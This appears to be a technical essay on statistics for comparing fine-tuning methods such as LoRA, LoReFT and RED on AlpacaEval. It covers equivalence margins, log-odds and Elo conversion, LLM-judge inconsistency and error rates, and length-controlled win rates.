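Equivalence tests often use a 90% interval, which for RED is −3.0 to +3.4 and leads to the same conclusions. Paired verdicts could have supported the claim that RED is at most 2 points worse, but only if the correlation between them was above about 0.66.

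So RED matches this LoRA run if 5 points is an acceptable margin, but the evidence is too thin to show parity if the margin is 2. Five points seems generous to me, because the seven published win rates span only 4.67 points, from full fine-tuning to LoReFT. Anyone who uses that margin to call RED equal to LoRA must also dismiss LoReFT's 4.12-point lead.

The margin also has to be set before the results are seen, because a researcher who has seen the interval can always find a margin that it fits inside. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. Neither laboratory in the LoRA comparison names a margin, and Wu and colleagues emphasise that RED had the highest win rate of their three methods, which is a claim about ranking.

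The Stanford group makes one claim that sounds like equivalence, which is that LoReFT comes within 1% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 86.30. The measured gap is 0.70 points, but its interval runs from −4.1 to +2.7, so the data are compatible with LoReFT being four points behind.

A 2-point margin needs a bigger test. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here v is the variance of the difference between two models' scores on one question, and δ is the difference that matters. The constants give a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success. For two equally good methods near 81.5%, v is about 0.30 without pairing. Showing that one is at most 2 points worse then takes about 5,900 prompts, or about 3,000 with pairing at a correlation of 0.5. A 5-point margin takes about 950 prompts without pairing and 470 with it. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are therefore enough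 for the 5-point margin, at least with pairing, but not for the 2-point margin.

### Points near 50% and near 90%

Another weakness of a margin in percentage points is that its meaning depends on how high the scores are. LoReFT's extra 4.12 points reduce the share of prompts it loses from 18.52% to 14.40%, or by 22%. The same gain would reduce losses by 8% from a starting score of 50%, and by 41% from a starting score of 90%.

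Log-odds allow for this. They are the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, p / (1 − p). LoRA wins 4.40 times for every loss and LoReFT 5.94 times, so their log-odds are 1.48 and 1.78, a gap of 0.30. Multiplying the gap by 400 / ln 10, about 174, converts it to points on the Elo rating scale used in chess, where 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds.

| Change in win rate | Gap in log-odds | Gap in Elo points |
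|---|---|---|
| 50.00% to 54.12% | 0.17 | 29 |
| 81.48% to 85.60% | 0.30 | 52 |
| 90.00% to 94.12% | 0.58 | 100 |

LoReFT's lead over LoRA is 52 Elo points, with a rough interval of 6 to 98, while RED's is about 2. A loss of 5 percentage points from LoRA's score equals 0.30 in log-odds, or about 52 Elo points, the same size as LoReFT's lead. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a loss of 5 percentage points from GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9.2% equals about 146 Elo points. A margin in percentage points that seems reasonable on one version of the test can be far too large on the other, so it is safer to state the margin in log-odds.

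The conversion also suggests that LoReFT would beat LoRA on about 57% of prompts in a direct contest. This assumes that each model has a single strength, and that the difference in strength sets the odds between any two models (the Bradley–Terry model). The assumption is strong, because real models are good at some requests and bad at others.

### Comparing two models through a third

In the published runs, the judge compared each method only with text-davinci-003, which can mislead. Suppose, for example, that the judge gives every answer a quality score and always picks the one with the higher score.

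| Prompt | Reference model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

A and B each beat the reference model on four of five prompts, so both have a win rate of 80% and the log-odds gap between them is zero. But when they are compared head to head, A beats B on prompts 1, 2, 3 and 5, which is also 80%. The reference answers are weak, so a win over them shows that an answer was good enough but not how good it was.

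Win rates against the reference model can even rank A and B in the opposite order from a direct comparison. If A scored 2 instead of 8 on the first prompt, its win rate would drop to 60%, below B's 80%, but it would still beat B on three of the five prompts.

The same could be true of RED and LoRA. Fudan had both models' answers to all 805 prompts and could have asked GPT-4 to compare them directly. A direct comparison would also be more precise. If LoReFT beat LoRA on 57% of prompts, a direct comparison on the same prompts would put it more than four standard errors above an even split, whereas the indirect comparison puts it 2.2 standard errors ahead.

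### Whether judges' preferences are transitive

The invented judge was consistent. If it preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C, a property called transitivity. Real judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval's prompts. They took three models at a time, had a judge compare each pair twice in each order, and averaged the results.

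With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences among three models were circular on 4% of prompts when two models were similar and the third was clearly weaker, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were circular on 21 to 23% of prompts, barely below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for every pair.

The case with two similar models and a weaker third is the closest to the comparison of LoRA, RED and text-davinci-003. The 4% is encouraging, but the laboratories used a slightly different judge from GPT-4 Turbo, and AlpacaEval shows each pair in one random order instead of both. Xu and colleagues found that judging both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistency by 17 to 44%. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but increased the number of circles.

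When GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of 20 models were averaged over all prompts, they no longer contained circles, in which it preferred a first model to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. The win rates were still mildly inconsistent. GPT-4 Turbo, which was also a contestant, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus with a win rate of 0.68. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts a win rate of 0.68 for GPT-4 Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the judge gave it 0.72.

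This example is weaker evidence than it seems. Its four-point gap is about the size of LoReFT's lead, but by the binary formula, sampling error in the three win rates could produce a gap that large. A perfectly consistent judge's win rates can also differ from the Bradley–Terry prediction, as the invented example shows.

The choice of reference model affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each one in turn as the reference, and only 20% of the models kept the same place throughout. Some of that movement is probably noise, since models with similar scores swap places easily. When they instead compared every model with every other one, the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 81.4% to 85.4%, without any correction for length.

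*ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to clean judges' training data, says non-transitivity severely undermines the reliability of these comparisons. That seems too strong for a judge like GPT-4 Turbo. For RED and LoRA, I worry less about circular preferences than about the lack of a direct comparison.

### Errors in the judge's verdicts

So far, the judge's preference has counted as the truth. If the aim is to learn what people prefer, the judge's mistakes matter too, and more prompts will not remove them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is how often it approves an answer that people approve, and specificity, q₀, is how often it rejects one that people reject. The expected raw score is then

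raw score = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true score + (1 − q₀)

In their running example, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, so the bracket is 0.6 and every true difference shrinks to 60% of its size. A method that people liked 8 points less would score only 4.8 points lower with this judge, which is within a 5-point margin. Judge errors of this kind make it harder to show that a method is better and easier to claim parity.

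The problem is worse if the judge's error rates differ between the methods, because that can create a gap in scores where people see no difference. Suppose people preferred LoRA's and LoReFT's answers to the reference answers equally often, about 86% of the time, and GPT-4's specificity was 0.7 for both. If GPT-4 recognised 90% of LoRA's better answers and 95% of LoReFT's, the resulting scores would be roughly the published ones.

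Such differences do occur. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known solutions. In maths, Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead, but the judges put it 4.6 and 3.8 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. In biology, it was 4.8 points ahead, but the judges put it more than 11 points behind. Gemma and Qwen are different model families, and answering exam questions is a different task from following instructions, so the size of the error may not carry over. LoRA and LoReFT share a base model and training data, which should make the judge's errors more alike. But Fiedler's maths result shows that a tight interval around a near-tie can still miss the true difference.

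The remedy is to have people label some of the same answers, then use those labels to estimate the error rates and correct the scores. The correction adds uncertainty. When Lee and colleagues corrected win rates on Chatbot Arena with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, their 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to test a margin of 2 or 5 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim if the rates differ. Neither laboratory reports such rates for its Llama-2 models. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that found a high correlation between GPT-4's verdicts and human assessments, but a judge's verdicts can correlate highly with human assessments overall and still be biased by a few points towards one method's answers.

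## How answer length moves the score, and how to correct for it

A judge's errors distort a comparison most when they favour one method. Answer length could easily cause such errors, because AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher and two fine-tuning methods may teach a model to write answers of different lengths. Dubois and colleagues measured this bias on AlpacaEval 2.0 and designed the length-controlled win rate to correct for it.

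### The same models, asked for more or less

Six models answered the prompts in three ways: as usual, with the added instruction "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with an instruction to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. These are the win rates of three of them, in per cent:

| Model | Concise | Concise, length-controlled | Standard | Standard, length-controlled | Verbose | Verbose, length-controlled |
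|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo is also the reference model, so its standard score is 50% by construction. When asked for detail, it beat its own standard answers 64.3% of the time. When asked to be concise, it scored 22.9%, lower than Mixtral, a much weaker open model, scored when asked for detail. Asking for detail also moved Claude 2.1 from below Mixtral's standard score to well above it. A developer could pass a rival on the leaderboard by adding one sentence to the prompt.

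Length control narrows GPT-4 Turbo's scores to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and its concise answers again score higher than any answers from the other five models. Across the models, the standard deviation over the three instructions falls from about 25% of the score to 10%.

The improvement is uneven, though. In log-odds, GPT-4 Turbo's gap between concise and verbose answers falls from 1.80 to 0.39 and Mixtral's practically disappears, but Claude 2.1's only falls from 1.16 to 0.67. The gap for Alpaca 7B, the weakest of the six, doesn't shrink (0.38 before and 0.44 after). Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

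Length also affected the ordinary leaderboard, where nobody had added such instructions. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, rose from a 15.8% win rate to 30.2% with length control and gained 20 places. A Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than GPT-4 Turbo's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. The largest losses in rank were among open models trained on preference feedback, which fits the suspicion that their developers had, deliberately or not, exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

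### The regression

The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the reference model's. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another. The choice of model affects the verdict directly, through the answer's quality, and indirectly, through its length. They want to keep only the direct effect.

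To separate the two, they fit a logistic regression, which adds up several contributions to the log-odds of winning and converts the sum z into a probability with the function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For tested model m, reference model b and prompt x, the sum is

z = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

It has three terms:

- The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model. It is the same for every prompt.
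- The length term depends on Δ, the tested answer's length minus the reference answer's. Dividing by s, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so the first few hundred extra characters matter much more than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
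- The instruction term allows for prompts that are easier or harder for the reference model. GPT-4 Turbo might be much better at coding prompts than at others, for instance. The number γₓ belongs to the prompt, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how closely the tested model's results follow it. This term has nothing to do with length, but it explains some of the variation between prompts and so makes the other estimates more precise.

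Dubois and colleagues first fit one regression to all the models on the leaderboard, with ψₘ − ψ_b fixed at 1, to estimate γₓ for each of the 805 prompts. They then keep these values and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the other models' scores. Because every model has the same opponent, they can drop θ_b and ψ_b, which leaves three coefficients to fit per model.

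With 128 models, there are 1,189 coefficients to estimate from about 103,000 verdicts, which is plenty of data. Dubois and colleagues still penalise large coefficients (L2 regularisation) and use five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fit on data held back from it, so that the procedure also works with fewer models or prompts.

The length-controlled win rate is the average, across prompts, of the win probability predicted from the other two terms when the length term is set to zero. It is therefore an average of predictions, not of the judge's actual verdicts. It still behaves like a win rate, because a model compared with itself has z = 0 on every prompt and swapping the two models only reverses the sign of z.

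### A worked example

Suppose a tested model has a model term of 0.2, a φ of 0.8 and an instruction coefficient of 1, and s is 500 characters. These numbers and the three prompts below are invented.

| Prompt | Extra length | tanh(Δ / s) | Instruction term | z with length | Chance of winning | z without length | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1,000 | 0.96 | +0.5 | 1.47 | 81.3% | 0.7 | 66.8% |
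| 2 | +500 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.81 | 69.2% | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| 3 | −250 | −0.46 | −0.5 | −0.67 | 33.9% | −0.3 | 42.6% |

On the first prompt, length contributes 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.77 to z, so z is 0.2 + 0.77 + 0.5 = 1.47. Without the length term, z is 0.7. On the third prompt, the tested model's answer was shorter than the reference, so removing the length term raises the model's chance of winning. Over the three prompts, the predicted win rate is 61.5% with the length term and 54.8% without it, so answer length adds 6.7 points to this model's win rate.

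The instruction term also lets Dubois and colleagues predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard without having the judge compare their answers directly. This method refines the Bradley–Terry calculation that gave LoReFT a win rate of about 57% over LoRA, but its result is still a prediction.

### Cheating with short answers

A correction that compensates for short answers creates a new way to cheat. Someone could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the reference answers and about as long. The model would then lose on nearly all the short answers and win on most of the others. A regression without safeguards would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate for answers as long as the reference answers.

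Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a regression without a penalty raised it to 25.9%. They therefore added a weak penalty on φ, so that the fit explains a model's results with the model term first and uses length only for what remains. The penalty lowered the score to 12.2% and did not noticeably change the scores of ordinary models. Even with the penalty, the altered answers score more than three times their raw win rate, but that is still far below the 38.1% that GPT-4's intact answers score with length control.

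### How the correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98

Correcting a score for length is useful only if it brings the score closer to what people prefer. To check this, Dubois and colleagues ranked the 38 models that appeared on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena by their results on each, then calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. They used rankings because win rates don't rise in a straight line with Arena's Elo ratings. The correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.94 for the raw win rates and 0.98 for the length-controlled ones.

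The improvement is probably real, but 38 models is a small sample. Dubois and colleagues ran a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, and got a p-value of 0.07 for the difference, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also regard Chatbot Arena as only a "silver standard", because its voters may reward surface features over qualities such as factual accuracy.

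A correlation of 0.98 also leaves room for errors between closely ranked models. With 38 models and no ties, a model's positions in the two rankings would typically differ by about two places, compared with about four at 0.94. The models ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and a score can rank such a varied group well overall but still put similar models in the wrong order. Two versions of Llama-2 7B tuned on the same data are likely to rank close together. The correlation is good evidence that length control helps in general, but it doesn't establish that the corrected score can rank LoRA and LoReFT correctly.

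### Simpler corrections

Before the regression, people proposed two easier ways to correct for length. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for prompts where the tested model's answer is longer than the reference and one for prompts where it is shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw score by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues compared both with their own method.

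| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity instructions | Points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced score is noisy when one group of prompts is small. If only 20 of a model's 805 answers were shorter than the reference, those 20 would determine half its score. If the model won 80% of those comparisons, that group alone would contribute a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is more than LoReFT's lead over LoRA.

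Length normalisation works surprisingly well for a crude method, and it is harder to game by cutting answers than the regression is. However, the result is no longer a proper win rate, because swapping the two models doesn't generally turn 60% into 40%. The method needs only a win rate and average lengths, so readers can use it when they have a paper's summary figures but not the answers themselves.

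### When every answer is longer

The regression estimates the effect of length by comparing a model's longer answers with its shorter ones. This comparison isn't possible if the model always writes more than the reference model. Every model must therefore have some long and some short answers, a requirement called positivity in causal inference. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, object that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

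Suppose a model's answers are all so much longer than the reference answers that tanh is about 0.95 on every prompt, and ignore the instruction term. A model term of 0.2 with a φ of 0.8 gives z = 0.2 + 0.76 = 0.96, and so does a model term of 0.96 with a φ of zero. Both fits predict a raw win rate of 72%, so we can't choose between them from the verdicts, but the length-controlled win rate is 55% under the first and 72% under the second. The penalty on φ, meant as a safeguard against cutting answers short, favours the second fit, in which length doesn't matter. A consistently wordy model would then keep most of its advantage.

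D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their own experiments. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, in 20 ways on prompts from UltraFeedback. One version learned to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, the second-largest gain of the 20. They thought this gain was too large given its results on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, where its best checkpoint gained 2.45 points.

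The suspicion is reasonable, but the example doesn't support it very strongly. On a later set of MixEval-Hard questions, the same version's best gain was 5.05 points, tied for fourth among the 20, so its length-controlled score looks less odd. Three versions whose answers grew by more than 6,000 characters had length-controlled changes of −22.29, −0.47 and +1.87 points, so very long answers don't guarantee a high score. The suspect version also imitated GPT-4 Turbo, which was the judge, and the judge may simply have scored its answers higher because they resembled its own.

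The objection holds in principle even if the example is doubtful. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues sensibly suggest prompting such a model for shorter or longer answers until the regression has both short and long ones. This would require another round of judging.

### Useful length and other matters of style

Even a perfect estimate of the length-controlled win rate might not be what a developer wants to know. Some answers are longer because they contain an extra example or a necessary warning, and setting the length term to zero removes credit for these as well as for padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their score is for people who want to compare models as if their answers were equally long, which someone choosing a model for detailed explanations may not want. Human raters in the data behind AlpacaEval also somewhat preferred longer answers, so the judge's preference for length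 may partly reflect theirs.

Features other than length can also sway a judge. Judges may favour lists, for example, and an answer can gain a list without getting longer. One could add a term for lists to the regression, like the one for length, provided that it changes sign when the two models swap places. The published correction has no such term, and Dubois and colleagues tested it only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English prompts.

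### Could length explain LoReFT's lead?

LoReFT's lead over LoRA is 0.30 in log-odds. Instructing GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%, a gain of 0.59 in log-odds, or about twice LoReFT's lead. A difference in length could therefore plausibly account for the whole lead. However, the two figures come from different versions of the test. GPT-4 judged LoReFT and LoRA against text-davinci-003, and its bias toward longer answers may be weaker or stronger than that of GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in the other version. The instruction to give more detail also probably changes length more than a switch from LoRA to LoReFT does.

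The extra length needed to explain LoReFT's lead depends on how long both methods' answers are compared with the reference answers. Suppose again that φ is 0.8 and s is 500 characters, both invented values. If LoRA's answers were as long as text-davinci-003's, LoReFT could gain the whole 0.30 by writing about 200 characters more. But if LoRA's answers were already 500 characters longer than the reference, tanh would be at 0.76 and could rise only to 1. Extra length could then add at most 0.19, so it couldn't explain all of LoReFT's lead.

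The second case may be closer to the truth, because text-davinci-003 is an older model and probably wrote shorter answers than a Llama-2 trained on UltraFeedback. But the regression is also least reliable in that case, since both methods might have few answers shorter than the reference.

The way LoReFT's settings were chosen is another reason to suspect length. The Stanford group searched for settings with a high raw AlpacaEval score, which gave an advantage to any setting that made answers longer. No such search is reported for LoRA.

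*ReFT* prints LoReFT's answers to two AlpacaEval prompts. One prompt asks for the layers of the TCP/IP networking model and one protocol per layer. LoReFT correctly lists four layers, but it names eleven protocols instead of four and adds a closing summary. The versions with half the rank and with 1,000 training examples also name at least two protocols for every layer. A judge biased toward long answers might reward such answers even though they depart from the instruction. However, this is only one prompt, and *ReFT* prints no LoRA answer for comparison.

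### How the decoding settings could matter

Both laboratories used the same repetition penalty and the same ban on repeated five-token sequences. These settings could still affect answer length differently, because an answer ends only when an end marker becomes the most likely next token.

The repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that the text already contains. The end marker normally hasn't appeared yet, so its score isn't lowered, and it becomes more likely relative to common words as the answer grows. A penalty of 1.1 changes little when one next token is much more probable than the rest, but when the probabilities are closer, it may end the answer early or push it towards new material. LoReFT was trained for 12 epochs and LoRA for three, so their next-token probabilities could well differ in how concentrated they are.

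The ban on repeated runs of tokens matters most for a model that tends to loop, since the model must either stop or write something else. The ban seems to have changed the spelling in the TCP/IP answers. After writing "Transmission Control Protocol" once, LoReFT writes "Transmission ControlProtocol" the second time, and the half-rank version writes "Transmission Control protocol". Llama-2 probably splits the opening bracket and those three words into exactly five tokens, in which case the ban would have forced the odd spellings.

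Stanford's limit of 2,048 new tokens would cut off only AlpacaEval answers that failed to stop on their own. Wu and colleagues do not state the limit they used for LoRA. If it was much lower, some of LoRA's longest answers may have been cut off, which would make them shorter and worse.

The methods themselves could also produce answers of different lengths. LoRA's changed weights act on every token, including the one at which the answer should end, while LoReFT edits only the prompt's representations. If the effect of those edits fades over a long answer, LoReFT may have less effect on where the answer ends, and its answers may run on. This is a guess, and twelve epochs of training on complete answers may have prevented this.

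### The missing answer lengths

Neither *ReFT* nor Wu and colleagues report average answer lengths with their AlpacaEval scores, so the two papers alone don't provide enough data to calculate length-controlled win rates for these runs. The full regression requires the length of every answer and the verdict on every prompt, for both methods. It also requires values of γₓ for AlpacaEval 1.0, because the version 2.0 values measure each prompt's difficulty for a different reference model.

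The average answer lengths would be enough for a rough length-normalised comparison. Anyone who still has the answers could count their characters in minutes. Otherwise, another laboratory could generate new answers and measure those, using the instruction-tuned LoReFT weights that the Stanford group has released and the code from Wu and colleagues.

Length control would probably shrink LoReFT's lead over LoRA if LoReFT's answers are longer, and increase it if they are shorter. RED leads LoRA by only about 0.01 in log-odds, so even a slight difference in length could reverse their order.

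## Length-controlled results for LoReFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later measured length-controlled win rates for the same kinds of method in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with full fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT and tested every version on AlpacaEval 2.0. The team, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, ran all the methods itself, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the 2024 table, which is that its baselines were copied from another laboratory.

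The team's aim was to test a method of its own, post-block steering. Llama's feed-forward block turns a hidden state h into W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h), where the three W's are weight matrices and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Adila and colleagues compare a small change to h with small changes to the matrices. To first order, the two effects have the same form, except that changing W_d adds a term that a change to h can't supply. An edit placed after the block can supply it. They therefore edit the hidden state after the block, at the point where the model has added the block's input back to its output. The edit is

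h′ = h + W₂φ(W₁h)

where W₁ reduces the hidden state to r numbers and W₂ turns them back into a full-width change. The linear version leaves out φ, which makes it DiReFT without the bias, at every layer. The derivation holds only for small changes, as the team acknowledges, so the case for the method rests mostly on its experiments.

### The March 2026 results

Every method was trained for three epochs on Alpaca-Cleaned, which has about 52,000 examples. ReFT appears twice, once in its published sparse form (rank 4 at four layers) and once at rank 16 in all layers, which gives it the same budget as post-block steering. The last two columns compare each method with rank-8 LoRA, assuming the scores are independent and the reported standard errors are correct.

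| Method | Share trained | Length-controlled win rate | Reported standard error | Lead over rank-8 LoRA | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 11.49 | 0.51 | +0.97 | −0.4 to +2.3 |
| Post-block steering, nonlinear | 0.05% | 11.34 | 0.48 | +0.82 | −0.5 to +2.2 |
| Post-block steering, linear | 0.05% | 11.00 | 0.53 | +0.48 | −0.9 to +1.9 |
| ReFT, all layers | 0.05% | 10.96 | 0.43 | +0.44 | −0.8 to +1.7 |
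| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.26% | 10.52 | 0.48 | – | – |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.52% | 9.59 | 0.40 | −0.93 | −2.2 to +0.3 |
| ReFT, four layers | 0.004% | 9.50 | 0.49 | −1.02 | −2.4 to +0.3 |

All six intervals include zero, so the results don't establish a difference between either version of ReFT and rank-8 LoRA. Adila and colleagues write that both of their own versions outperform LoRA. Both did score higher, but chance could account for either lead.

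Sparse ReFT comes closest to a detectable difference from LoRA. A paired analysis would show it to be detectably worse if the two methods' scores had a correlation above about 0.43 across prompts.

Testing for parity requires converting the margins through log-odds. The 2-point margin from the 2024 comparison becomes about 1.1 points here, and the 5-point margin becomes about 2.5. Given the reported errors, all-layer ReFT passes the test of being no worse than rank-8 LoRA even at the stricter 1.1-point margin. Sparse ReFT fails at that margin and only narrowly passes at 2.5 points.

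The LoRA baseline also looks stronger than Fudan's. Rank-8 corrections to all seven weight matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B have 20,971,520 parameters, which matches the 0.26% in the table. Attention-only corrections would have about a third as many, so this LoRA is almost certainly not the attention-only form that produced the 81.48.

### Which win rate the standard errors belong to

The reported standard errors look too small. A model that wins 10.5% of 805 yes-or-no verdicts has a standard error of about 1.1 points, more than twice the error in the table. AlpacaEval 2.0's judge outputs probabilities, which vary less than yes-or-no verdicts, but that may not explain the whole difference. Adila and colleagues describe the errors as standard errors across the 805 instructions but don't specify whether they apply to the raw or the length-controlled win rate.

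Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of AlpacaEval's software documentation, defines the standard error as the error of the judge's average preference over the instructions. This is the standard error of the raw win rate. If each verdict is yes or no, a standard error of 0.5 percentage points would correspond to a raw win rate of about 2%.

A rate that low is conceivable, since *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) reports a raw rate below 3% for Llama-2 7B tuned on the original Alpaca data. Length control also raises the scores of models that write short answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a Llama-2 70B trained on preference data averages 211 words per answer, against 324 for GPT-4 Turbo, and length control raises the Llama model's score from 8.6% to 13.1%. But going from 2% to over 10% would take a much larger correction, about twice as large in log-odds as the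 one Dubois and colleagues found for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

The errors could instead describe the length-controlled rate, if the team calculated them from the spread of the regression's predictions across prompts. A standard deviation of 14 points between prompts would give an error of 0.5. That error would also be too small, because the calculation treats the regression's coefficients as exact, although a new set of prompts would change them too.

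Neither kind of error measures how much the length-controlled win rate would change with new prompts. If the errors belong to raw win rates near 2%, the same uncertainty in log-odds is about 2.3 points at a win rate of 10.5%. If they come from the predictions, the simple formula's 1.1 points is probably a better guess. Even with a standard error of 1.1 points, the interval for the difference between any two methods in the table includes zero. The widest gap, between full fine-tuning and sparse ReFT, has an interval from −1.0 to +5.0. The interval for all-layer ReFT's lead over rank-8 LoRA runs from −2.6 to +3.5, which is too wide for the stricter margin and borderline for the looser one.

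A bootstrap that refits the regression on each resample would settle the question with little compute. It still wouldn't capture variation between training runs, and the team doesn't report how many runs it used for each instruction-tuning score. Its reasoning results are averages of five runs.

### Configuration and tuning

At face value, the way ReFT is set up matters more than the choice between ReFT and LoRA. The two ReFT versions are 1.46 points apart, while the better ReFT leads the better LoRA by 0.44 and the weaker ReFT trails the weaker LoRA by 0.09. Using the reported errors, the interval for the gap between the ReFT versions runs from +0.2 to +2.7, which excludes zero, but it would include zero if the true errors were near 1.1. The all-layer version trains about 12.5 times as many parameters as the sparse one, based on the shares in the table. It also has a higher rank and more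 layers, so it's unclear from this comparison which change helped.

The 2024 claim rests on the sparse version of LoReFT, which led LoRA by 52 Elo points that year. In the March 2026 results, much the same configuration is about 20 Elo points behind rank-8 LoRA. Elo gaps from tests with different reference models and judges aren't strictly comparable, but this is a large change. The stronger LoRA baseline, the length correction, the new base model, the training data or the shorter training could explain it. Adila and colleagues report neither raw win rates nor answer lengths, so the effect of the length correction is unknown. The results favour interventions that train 0.05% of the model's parameters more than those that train 0.004%.

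Chance is enough to explain the rank-16 LoRA's low score, but if the drop is real, it must come from training rather than a lack of capacity, because a rank-16 correction can represent anything a rank-8 correction can. The learning rate is an obvious possible cause. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning at recognising unsafe prompts, with 15 training runs per method. With new learning rates, LoRA's accuracy rose by 1.88 points and full fine-tuning's fell by 0.56, which changed the result from inconclusive to equivalent within one point. The size of the effect may not carry over, because that study used a classification task and a different kind of model.

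For instruction tuning, the team tried two learning rates each for full fine-tuning and LoRA and kept the better score. They used a fixed rate of 0.002 for post-block steering and don't state ReFT's rate. Keeping the better of two scores helps full fine-tuning and LoRA even if both rates are equally good. If the scores had independent random errors of 0.5 points, the better one would be about 0.3 points too high on average, and less if the two models succeed on similar prompts.

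So the stated procedure slightly favours the baselines over the team's own method. It is less clear how the team chose 0.002. That is four times the rate its search had chosen for the same model on three of four listed reasoning tasks, so the team probably didn't just carry it over from those. If the team chose it after trial runs on instruction following, post-block steering had some tuning too.

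It is hard to say whether three epochs under-trained ReFT. The Stanford group trained LoReFT for 12, so ReFT saw far fewer examples in total this time. *ReFT* includes reruns with three epochs, but only for reasoning tasks. The appendix in Adila and colleagues gives a batch size of eight for all models. If this applied to instruction tuning, three epochs took about 19,500 training steps, more than three times LoReFT's 6,000 in 2024, though the steps were noisier.

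### Scores near the floor

Every model in the March 2026 table loses about nine in ten comparisons to GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline in version 2.0. The 2024 models beat text-davinci-003, the baseline in version 1.0, more than four times in five. Most prompts in both tests therefore provide little information about how the models differ, because a passable answer and an excellent one usually both win on version 1.0 and usually both lose on version 2.0.

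For yes-or-no verdicts on 805 prompts, the loss of precision is easy to calculate:

| Win rate | Example | Standard error in points | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | upper limit for Llama-2 7B on Alpaca data, version 2.0, raw | 0.6 | 36 |
| 10.5% | rank-8 LoRA, March 2026 | 1.1 | 20 |
| 50% | two evenly matched models | 1.8 | 12 |
| 81.5% | Fudan's LoRA, version 1.0 | 1.4 | 16 |
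| 95.3% | GPT-4, version 1.0 | 0.7 | 29 |

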